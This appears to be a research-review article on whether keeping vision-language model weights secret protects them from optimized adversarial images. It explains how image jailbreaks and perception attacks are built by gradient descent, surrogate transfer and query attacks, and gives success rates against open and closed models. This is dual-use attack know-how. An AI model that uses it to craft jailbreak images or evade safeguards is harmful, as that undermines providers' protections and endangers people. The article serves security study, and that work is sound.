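# Whether withholding model weights protects multimodal systems from optimized image attacks

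## Optimized images and what an attacker lacks without the weights

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chat assistants use VLMs to describe photographs, read receipts and work from screenshots. A VLM's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and customers can use those closed models only through an app or a programming interface.

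Anyone who has the weights of a vision-language model (VLM) can build an optimized image attack against it. They start with a photograph or random noise and adjust the pixels a little at a time until the image makes the model do what they want. Researchers have done this to open-weight models since 2023 without much trouble. Closed models are harder to attack, perhaps much harder. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on more than 40 open models, in which such images rarely worked on a model they were not built for. If that result carries over to commercial products, keeping the weights secret is already a defence, and it takes little effort. How well it protects a model depends on what an attacker lacks without the weights.

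### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts, which *FreqDoor* (2026) lists as a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The visual encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize what is in each region. The connector is a small network that converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes the answer.

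Google's open-weight Gemma 3 is an example, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder is a version of SigLIP, a public network, with about 417 million parameters. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 and produces one vector per square, or 4,096 vectors. Averaging over neighbouring squares reduces these to 256. The connector, a single linear map, then gives each of the 256 the same width as a word vector. Other models follow a similar plan but differ in the details. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the connector merges 1,024 vectors into 256 before they enter a 28-layer language model, according to *Corrupted but Correct* (2026).

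In the notation of *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), with φ for the encoder, P for the connector, x for the image and T for the vectors of the text, the language model's input is

H = [ P(φ(x)) ; T ].

A changed pixel in x therefore reaches the language model only through φ and P. Two properties of this path matter to an attacker. First, the vectors in P(φ(x)) can take almost any value, including values outside the fixed dictionary that word vectors come from. Second, every operation along it is smooth, so we can use calculus to find how a tiny change in any pixel shifts the probability of any answer.

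Text can't be adjusted smoothly like an image, because a word can only be swapped for another word. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) shows how much this mattered at the time. The two text attacks it tested, which could choose thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), drew toxic output from the language model Vicuna in at most 8% of cases. Optimized images succeeded in 100% of cases on four VLMs, some of them built on Vicuna. Stronger text attacks appeared that same year, so the gap partly reflects the weakness of the text attacks tested.

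### How the optimization works

The attacker first needs a number that measures how far the model is from misbehaving. The usual choice, and the one Schaeffer and colleagues used, is the negative log-probability of the responses the attacker wants:

L(x) = − Σₙ log p(yₙ | qₙ, x)

Here qₙ is a request, yₙ is the response the attacker wants, and p is the probability that the model gives exactly yₙ when it receives qₙ with the image x. A pair's term is zero if the model is certain to give the response, and about 6.9 if the probability is one in a thousand. Summing over many pairs pushes the search towards one image that works for many requests, including requests that were not in the sum.

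The attacker then lowers L by projected gradient descent, a method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test for image classifiers. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one slope for every colour value in the image, and the slope tells whether raising that value would raise or lower L. Each value moves by a small amount α in the direction that lowers it. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed outside the permitted range. (Mądry and colleagues write a plus sign, since they were driving up a classifier's error on the correct label.)

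The permitted range is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any colour value:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each one move by 16 levels, about 6% of the scale.

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need much luck to optimize an image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and got nearly the same final loss every time. They worked with small classifiers, but VLMs have been no harder to attack. Schaeffer and colleagues let every pixel take any value and jailbroke each VLM they attacked in under 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. Jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

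### Image jailbreaks and perception attacks

An image jailbreak makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimized an image to make the open model MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions and graded the outputs by hand. For instructions asking for attacks on people's identity, the share of harmful outputs rose from 26.2% with an ordinary picture to 61.5% when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, and to 78.5% with no limit. For violence and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover, it rose from 50.1% to 80.0% at the 16/255 limit. MiniGPT-4 was plainly not well guarded to begin with, so only the increase should be credited to the image. Researchers have since reported higher totals. In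 *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) reached up to 93% on certain models with a single image.

A perception attack makes a model report something other than what a person sees in the picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered photographs by at most 16/255, so that they still looked like the originals, and asked commercial models to describe them. The models often described a different picture that the researchers had chosen in advance. In August 2026, the attack worked 66.7% of the time across five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures at least 0.5 in similarity, which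 is much easier to achieve than extracting usable help with a crime.

The budget means different things for jailbreaks and perception attacks. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user, and nobody else has to look at the image, so it can be pure static. A perception attack typically targets a system that works for someone else, such as a content filter or a shopping agent, and the image may also have to get past human viewers.

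Secrecy may also protect less against attacks that change what a model reports than against jailbreaks. An attacker can change what a model reports by targeting only the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) pushes the encoder's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, and never runs the gradient through the language model. Encoders trained for similar purposes may well respond alike, in which case an attacker can use a public one in place of a secret one. The jailbreak loss L, however, contains the language model's own probabilities, which depend on how a particular connector feeds a particular language model. This is a reason to expect jailbreaks to transfer less well, but it isn't proof, and *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) broke several open VLMs, with a high success rate, using images derived from the vision encoder alone.

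### What secrecy takes away, and what it leaves

Without the weights, an attacker mainly lacks the gradient, which measures how a small change to each colour value in the image would affect the model's output. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, the size Schaeffer and colleagues used, has 786,432 colour values. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the network. Estimating it by changing one value at a time would take 786,432 queries for a single step. It would also require an interface that reports probabilities, but a chat window returns only text.

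The attacker also loses access to the internal features, the vectors that the encoder and connector produce on the way to an answer. An encoder-only attack uses these to guide its optimization. The attacker also can't see the exact preprocessing, meaning the resizing and rescaling that happens before the encoder, though this is a smaller loss than it looks. Qwen2.5-VL's published image processor contains operations that block gradients, and *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) got around them by writing an equivalent version that lets gradients through. The public code made this easy, whereas with a closed model the attacker has to guess how images are preprocessed.

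Finally, an attacker without the weights cannot test images in private. Someone with the weights can run a million attempts on their own hardware without anyone knowing, but every attempt on a closed model goes through the provider, who can charge for it, log it, limit the rate of attempts and close the account.

An attacker without the weights can still see the model's answers, read whatever the developer has published about its design, and use related public models, since developers commonly build VLMs from existing parts. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) combine the public encoder SigLIP2 with language models from the public Qwen3 family and a newly trained two-layer connector. Gemma 3 shares its SigLIP encoder with another Google family, T5Gemma 2. If a company built a closed product the same way, anyone could download its encoder even though the company withheld the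 product's weights.

Researchers describe these situations with three terms. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker as one with little or none beyond the ability to send queries, and grey-box attackers as everything in between. For VLMs the dividing line is usually the weights:

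| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's weights | Exact gradients through the whole target |
| Grey-box | The weights of a component or a relative | Exact gradients through that part or relative |
| Black-box | The target's answers, or nothing | Gradients on unrelated models; estimates from answers |

NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. This resembles Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they require only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

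Grey-box access can help an attacker a lot. *PA-Attack* (2026), which uses only the vision encoder, compares grey-box methods at a budget of 2/255 with M-Attack, a black-box method, at 16/255. Even with eight times the budget, M-Attack was not very effective at lowering the target models' scores on ordinary tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because M-Attack was designed to make a model describe a chosen picture, not to lower scores in general.

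### The routes that remain

Four ways around the missing weights are left, and they ask for quite different things.

An attacker can optimize an image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that it transfers. This needs no contact with the target before the attack, so the provider has nothing to detect beforehand. Optimizing on several surrogates at once, as Jia and colleagues did with five, may help by favouring changes that do not depend on the quirks of one model.

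Transfer from a related model works the same way but is more likely to succeed. The attacker looks for an open model that shares the target's encoder, language model or training history. The difficulty is knowing whether such a model exists and how closely it is related to the target.

Query attacks use the target's own answers to improve the image. NIST separates score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in its outputs, from decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final output. Both test changes to many pixels at once instead of one value at a time, and they typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. That figure may not carry over to VLMs, which write free text rather than pick from a fixed list of labels. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* found that a query attack with access to answer probabilities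 did significantly worse than the white-box attacks it tested.

The last route is to obtain the weights through theft, a leak or the developer's own later release. The attacker then has everything in the white-box row of the table, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Putting a number on protection

To ask how much secrecy protects is to compare two success rates for the same goal on the same model, one with the weights and one without. Ordinary images also produce some bad outputs, and these have to come off both sides. With S₀ for the rate under an ordinary image:

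protection = 1 − (S_without − S₀) / (S_with − S₀)

A value of 1 means that the attacker without weights gains nothing, and 0 means that secrecy makes no difference. Qi and colleagues report figures that fit the formula, for three open models that they treated in turn as surrogate and as target. The numbers are percentages of outputs with at least one toxic attribute:

| Image optimized on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
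|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

For LLaVA, protection is about 0.74 against the more effective of the two images optimized on other models. For InstructBLIP, attacked with an image optimized on MiniGPT-4, it is about 0.14. Those two models share an encoder and the language model Vicuna. In the opposite direction, protection is 0.46. Three small models from 2023 can't settle the question, and the transfer figures favor the attacker because Qi and colleagues list the strongest result from four budgets for each pair. Eliciting toxic text is also much easier than eliciting useful help with a harmful request. Still, the spread from 0.14 to 0.74 within one experiment suggests that "without the weights" is too coarse a description of an attacker's position.

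For a closed model, outsiders can measure S_without but not S_with, because only the developer can run the white-box attack. The best available guess for S_with comes from open models, where white-box jailbreaks have succeeded nearly every time, so for jailbreaks most of the uncertainty is about S_without.

A success rate should also be reported with its date and the computing time, number of queries, and risk of losing the account that the attack involved. An attack that works after 50,000 logged queries threatens a provider less than one that works on the first upload. The date matters because the protection can weaken even when the product stays the same. A new open model that shares the product's encoder raises S_without, and a leak of the weights raises it to S_with.

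## Security theory: when a secret counts as protection

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. One is that an enemy can steal the system without causing trouble, and another is that correspondents can easily change their keys. Claude Shannon later put the first more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". Designers of modern ciphers usually publish the algorithm and hide only the key, a short random number that can be replaced at any time. Petitcolas argues more generally that any secret in a security system is a place where it can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

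Security engineers criticize reliance on a hidden design as "security through obscurity", but they don't object to hiding a cipher's key. Whether the criticism applies to closed models depends on whether weights are more like a design or a key. One reason to think it does is that an image that would jailbreak the model exists whether or not anyone can compute it, and withholding the weights doesn't remove it. OpenRT, which presents a toolkit for attacking models in tests, goes as far as claiming that obscurity gives closed models no protection. But the existence of such an image doesn't settle the question, because every cipher also has a key that would open it.

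### Key or design

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, compares a cipher to a door. The algorithm is the lock, whose mechanism a thief may study, and only the key is secret. For a VLM, the architecture and training method would be the lock and the weights the key. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, similarly list weights among the things a defender might keep secret, but they want any serious test to give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. By that standard, a provider can't count hiding which encoder its product uses as protection.

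Weights also have to work like a key, which must first of all be unpredictable. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a strong cipher a guess that is wrong in one bit is as useless as any other wrong guess. Nobody could guess billions of weights either, but an attacker needs only gradients, and approximate ones can be good enough. Athalye and colleagues broke image classifiers containing a component that blocked gradients. They used a rough stand-in for that component when computing the gradient, but still ran each image through the real network. When they used the stand-in for both steps, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely. An attacker who has only a surrogate is in that weaker position, because the surrogate replaces the entire model in both steps.

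Keys are also independent of each other, so a burglar learns nothing about your key from your neighbour's. Models are often related, because developers reuse public encoders and train on similar data. Even without shared parts, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports, an image that fools one classifier often fools another with a different architecture and different training data. This is probably the main reason secret weights protect less well than a secret key. InstructBLIP's low protection of 0.14 against images optimized on MiniGPT-4 is what one would expect from two models that share some of their weights.

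Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret that a defence may rely on. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

Model weights fail the replacement condition because they are hard to replace after a leak. A computer can generate a new cryptographic key in a fraction of a second, and the old key can't decrypt messages encrypted with the new one. A developer whose weights leak has to train a new model, or at least retrain the old one, and move its customers to it. The stolen weights may still help attackers after that, because a new model built from the same encoder and similar data could be vulnerable to many of the same images.

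The extraction condition is harder to judge. Every answer a model gives depends on its weights and so carries some information about them. Carlini and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers recovered useful gradients from a classifier using only inputs and the labels it returned. Still, closed models are better protected than some well-known systems that relied on secrecy and failed, because their providers send out only answers. Film studios had to put the decryption key on every DVD so that players could show the film, and Pavlovic reports that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds.

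Weights make a poor key, but they aren't quite a design either. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain why neither category fits well in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it. In AI, the training data shapes what the system does, and an untrained network reveals too little about how the trained one will behave. A developer who hides the weights therefore hides both a secret and most of the mechanism.

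### Obscurity as a quantity

"Obscurity" can be more than an insult. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into a number. They start from the true adversarial risk of a model m with weights θ:

R(θ) = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and x′ any altered version within the perturbation budget ε. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model gets the altered image wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and E is the average over images. R is therefore the share of images for which some permitted change causes an error, whether or not anyone finds that change.

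No one can compute R for a large model, because the search would have to cover every permitted change. Researchers instead pick an attack f, which produces one altered image f(x) for each x, and measure

R_f(θ) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ].

The model's obscurity to f is the difference:

obscurity = R(θ) − R_f(θ).

It can't be negative, since an attack can't find more errors than exist. A low R_f can mean that the model is robust or that f is bad at searching, and we can't tell which from R_f alone.

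Uesato and colleagues, for example, studied a defence that used a denoiser, a network that cleans each image before a classifier sees it. Its designers had tested it with images optimized on the same classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test with changes of at most 2/255, the defended model still classified 75% of images correctly, so R_f = 0.25. They then computed gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier and reduced accuracy to 0, so R = 1. The obscurity to the surrogate attack was therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

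The surrogate attack had barely lowered accuracy at all, which means that the model also got roughly a quarter of unaltered images wrong. Putting 0.25 for S₀ into the earlier formula gives

protection = 1 − (0.25 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1.

By that measure, the missing information protected the model completely, even though the model itself had no robustness. If the white-box attack finds every error, obscurity equals protection multiplied by (S_with − S₀).

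Uesato and colleagues did the same for four other defences:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack | Obscurity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the image | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% | over 35 |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards typical ones | 75% | under 10% | over 65 |
| Denoiser | 75% | 0% | 75 |
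| Adversarial training | 47% | just under 47% | close to 0 |

In every row but the last, the original type of test used a close surrogate, which was the same classifier with the defence removed or simplified. The gap still ranged from 15 to 75 points. Evidently, similarity between surrogate and target doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer, which favours withholding weights. However, these were image classifiers from 2018, and the attacker only wanted a wrong label.

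Adversarial training, or training a model on attacked images, is the exception in the table. The original test already used the model's own gradients and left accuracy at 47%. A different kind of attack that needed no gradients was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 51%, so 47% is probably close to the model's real robustness.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Carlini and colleagues state that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way around. Someone who has the weights can ignore them and do whatever a black-box attacker would do, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box attack.

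Researchers learned to take the rule seriously because of gradient masking, where an attacker can't get a useful gradient from a model even though harmful inputs still exist. This sometimes happens by accident in training, but often the designer causes it, for example by adding a step that can't be differentiated, making the model behave randomly, or chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Standard attacks then fail, so the defence looks strong.

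Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from one leading 2018 conference, whose designers had reported robustness to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The random-resizing defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. They had called a more thorough attack computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran it and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

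They also listed warning signs. If black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, for instance, the white-box attack must be flawed, because that result breaks the rule. Designers began to treat passing this checklist as certification. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the signs don't cover every case of masking, so passing the test proves little.

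The pattern recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI system reads for a user), using attacks tuned to each defence. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

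Tests of one of those defences, MELON, give a rare direct measurement of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. An attack designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of how it works succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points.

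This evidence applies less directly to systems whose weights are withheld. Athalye and colleagues had the full network, so they could inspect the component that blocked the gradient and work around it. An attacker without the weights can't inspect that component. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* mostly used text, where human attackers are still very effective. More than 500 people took part in a contest and, as a group, broke every defence in it. For images, however, Nasr and colleagues point out that simple gradient methods break defences far more effectively than any human can. Withholding the weights therefore removes the tool that image attackers depend on most, but it makes little difference to someone who writes text jailbreaks by hand.

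A warning about evidence does carry over. If surrogate attacks fail on a closed model, this shows only that R_f is low for the attacks somebody tried, a test the denoiser would also have passed.

### Secrecy as one layer

The case for secrecy is stronger than its reputation suggests. Hall and colleagues object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, but they concede that the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it is "in a technical sense *correct*". If a designer builds in every good defence and then withholds the details, the attacker's job is harder because they must first find out how the system works.

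The security researcher Steven Bellovin took the same position in a remark quoted on a Tel Aviv University page, also titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. He said that designers should assume the enemy has the system, but can still keep it secret as an extra obstacle. For example, British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine were delayed partly because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

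Pavlovic goes further and questions the principle itself. Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Later cryptographers assumed that this power was limited, and modern cryptography grew out of that assumption. But cryptographers still assume that if an attack exists, somebody will find it. Real attackers have limited ingenuity and limited time to write programs, and Pavlovic suggests that defenders should benefit from those limits too. He imagines a bank account that can be robbed only by someone who proves that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Most experts believe that a proof exists, but the money would be quite safe because nobody has found one. The argument is somewhat weaker now, since Nasr and colleagues had language models propose and refine many of their attacks, and ingenuity of that kind gets easier to obtain every year.

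Secrecy also lets the defender watch for attacks. A defender who relies only on barriers has to guard every point, because an attacker needs just one gap. Pavlovic argues that the advantage shifts to the defender once the attacker has to operate where the defender can see, because a single sign of the attack is then enough to catch the attacker. Query attacks on a closed model put the attacker in that position.

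A calculation with invented numbers shows how secrecy and monitoring work together. Suppose an image optimized on the real weights would always work, one optimized on a surrogate works 2% of the time, and the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious images. An attacker with one account then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With ten accounts and 200 images, the probability is about 98%. Both figures are for independent attempts, and very similar images would tend to fail together. In this example, secrecy and monitoring would stop most casual attackers but few patient ones, who could also share a working image with everyone else.

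There is evidence that even a model with no white-box robustness can withstand many real attackers. The denoiser from the worked example won a competition in which it was tested against more than 100 attacks designed without access to it.

Critics such as Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish cryptography, which no existing computer can break, from a defence that can be broken with a few days of GPU time. They are right about whether the model is robust, but a provider estimating how many attacks to expect next month has good reason to care how much time and computing power each attack takes.

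The other reply is that secrecy keeps out people who would help find flaws. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and a malicious person may find it first. Hall and colleagues describe how security improved once companies invited outsiders to look for flaws and paid them for reports. They note that many AI products' terms of service still forbid or discourage such work.

That argument works best for flaws a developer can repair. A software company can often fix a bug within days of learning about it, but nobody knows how to remove a large model's weakness to optimized images. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI security may resemble biosecurity more than computer security for this reason. If outsiders can find flaws but the developer can't fix them, publishing the weights helps attackers more than anyone else. A developer can get much of the benefit of outside testing by running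 white-box attacks itself and giving a few trusted testers access to the weights. A provider that does neither is relying on the kind of obscurity Kerckhoffs warned about.

### What has to be measured

None of this establishes how large the gap is for a modern VLM. Uesato and colleagues observe that a model with no robustness can show anything from zero to its ordinary accuracy under a transfer attack, depending on how similar the surrogate is. Secrecy could therefore provide anything from no protection to full protection against that attack. Enough computing power lets an attacker try every key of a cipher, but more of it doesn't necessarily help with a transfer attack, because even a perfect attack on the surrogate may have no effect on the target.

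Researchers can't tell from descriptions of two models whether the models are similar enough for an attack to transfer, so they have to optimize images on one and test them on the other. For jailbreaks, where white-box attacks on open models already succeed nearly every time, the protection measured this way is an upper limit. A better surrogate or attack method can lower it, and a failed attack can't rule out that one exists.

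## Experiments on unrelated open models: whether image jailbreaks carry over

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, and it is the main evidence that secret weights protect a model from image jailbreaks. They mostly used Prismatic, a family of open VLMs that other researchers had built to compare designs. The Prismatic models pair various public encoders with various language models but share the same training code. The team used that code to build 18 more with newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma, for a total of more than 40 models to attack or test.

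The researchers optimized each image on one of three lists of harmful requests with compliant answers. One list was AdvBench, a standard set in which every answer begins with "Sure". Another held 48,000 requests on 51 topics, such as fraud and violent crime, which they generated with language models. They then tested each image on requests not used in the optimization. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, at least a hundred times as many as it took to break the attacked model, so they did not stop too early.

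Studies of transfer disagree partly because they score answers differently. Schaeffer and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to someone with a harmful goal), then rescaled the ratings to 0–1. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the answers were fully harmful and half were safe, or that every answer fell in the middle of the scale. They also tried two ready-made classifiers, including one from the HarmBench benchmark, but dropped both because the classifications often didn't match their own reading of the answers. They compared each optimized image with the original to see what the optimization had added.

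### One attack on more than 40 models

Researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimized against but had little effect on the others. This held whether or not the models shared an encoder or a language model, and whether the image started as noise or as a photograph. The researchers then optimized one image against each of three groups of eight models, because attacking several models at once had helped in earlier work on classifiers and text. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and failed on every model outside it. Images transferred only between models that were nearly identical.

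In the protection formula, S_without is about equal to S₀ and S_with is near its maximum, so protection is close to 1. Withholding weights therefore worked almost as well as it could in these experiments, although every model attacked could be jailbroken by someone who had its weights.

The Prismatic models should also have been easy targets, because they had no safety training after the encoder was joined to the language model, and joining the two tends to undo some of the language model's earlier safety training. This makes the failure to transfer more striking. It also makes the white-box successes weaker evidence about commercial VLMs, whose developers do train them to refuse harmful requests that come with images.

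One finding by Schaeffer and colleagues seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' figures, which imply a protection of only 0.14 for InstructBLIP against images from its close relative MiniGPT-4. The most likely reason is that the attacks had different goals. Qi and colleagues counted any toxic output in that test, while Schaeffer and colleagues gave a high score only to answers that would help someone do harm.

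Scoring may also explain a contradictory claim by Niu and colleagues (2024) that their image jailbreaks transferred between open models. They counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and they gave no rates for unattacked models. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same target model one of Niu's published requests, for a fake news story about a politician, without an image, it wrote nearly the same story.

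Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also found that image jailbreaks barely carried over to other models. They optimized their images on Chameleon, an open model that has no connector and converts an image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed dictionary, much as it converts words into tokens. This conversion blocks gradients, so they trained a small network to approximate it. Their best image, optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, drew harmful answers to 72.5% of new requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The rate stayed at 0% on the 30-billion-parameter version and was 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 8.8% without an attack. A text attack optimized on the same small Chameleon reached 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6.

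This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The 72.5% success rate was measured on a Chameleon with the approximating network still in place. When Rando and colleagues removed that network in a related test, images of this kind stopped working even on the small Chameleon, so we shouldn't expect them to work on other models. A second kind of image still succeeded 47.5% of the time without the network, so its failure to transfer is better evidence.

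### Why the images might not carry over

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks don't carry over because the optimizer has too many possible images to choose from. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible results. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 256 to the power 786,432, a number with about 1.9 million digits. The optimizer can therefore find an image that exploits the quirks of whichever models it is given, and using eight models doesn't narrow the search enough to produce an image that works on others. This would also explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one.

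Even with a perturbation budget of 16/255, each colour value can take up to 33 levels, so the number of possible images still has about 1.2 million digits. But the size of this space can't fully explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because images that fool classifiers come from a similarly vast space and often do transfer.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, have a different account, which depends on where an attack enters the model. A data-space attack changes the input itself. A representation-space attack changes the vectors that the model computes from the input. They compare the two in a simple model that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and gives the output

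f(x) = w · φ(x).

Now take a second model that computes the same outputs but stores its vectors in a different coordinate system, related to the first by an invertible matrix Q:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw, so that w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x).

Any change to the input x affects both models equally, because they give the same output for every input. If the attacker instead adds the same vector δ inside each model, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are generally different because the models' internal coordinates are oriented differently.

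If Q is a random rotation, the ratio of the effect on the second model to the effect on the first is the cosine of a random angle. This ratio averages zero, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. Its typical size is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of entries in the vector. For H = 4,096, a common width in language models, that is about 1.2%, and the chance that the ratio reaches a tenth is less than three in a billion.

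Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks on internal vectors mostly didn't. With language models, vectors inserted ahead of the text could jailbreak the attacked model but usually failed on others. Text jailbreaks optimized on two Prismatic VLMs transferred unevenly to the other 14, with success rates from 0 to 100%.

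They argue that an image works like a representation-space attack on a VLM. Text reaches every language model as words, but each connector learns its own way of converting images into vectors. When they gave different VLMs the same pictures, no two produced similar vectors at the connector's output. They also bypassed the encoder and connector and optimized the vectors directly for the language model, and those attacks transferred. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls the mismatch between connectors a natural defence.

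The experiments support this account better than the theorem does. An attacker changes pixels, which are the same input for every VLM, so an image jailbreak is a data-space attack by the paper's definitions. In the simple model it would transfer perfectly, because both models compute the same function. Real VLMs evidently compute different functions when the image is unusual enough. The account also has to allow for perception attacks, which pass through a connector and still transfer to closed products. Perhaps every connector learns to pass on what a picture shows. A change that makes the encoder represent the picture as showing something else would then work with any connector, unlike a change that depends on how one particular connector encodes images.

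If jailbreaks transfer because models are similar, the protection from withholding weights may not last. Gupta and colleagues point to work suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared 33 jailbreaks across 20 open-weight models and found more transfer between models that represented harmless prompts similarly. It then made models more alike through distillation (training one on another's outputs), using only harmless material, and transfer increased. An attacker might be able to do the same with a closed model's ordinary answers, although the provider could notice the traffic.

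Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) argue in *FORCE* that the optimizer is at fault instead, because it settles on fragile solutions. A successful image stopped working when they changed the attacked model's weights by as little as 0.0002, and an unrelated model differs by far more. They also found that an image comes to depend on fine, meaningless pixel detail late in the optimization. However, their remedy for both problems helped only a little. Across three open models, the success rate of a single image stayed at 26% on one, rose from 53% to 55% on another, and rose from 36% to 42% on the third.

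Lin and colleagues also report a figure that seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. They made 100 different images by the ordinary method, tried each one, and got a harmful answer to about half of all requests on those three models. But they give no rate for 100 harmless images, and a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on each independent try would do so at least once in 100 tries for 63% of requests. The same 100 images rarely worked on better-guarded models. For one set of requests, they succeeded with 1% on Llama 3.2 Vision, 5% on Qwen2.5-VL, 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1% each on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

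### UltraBreak: a jailbreak that transfers from one surrogate

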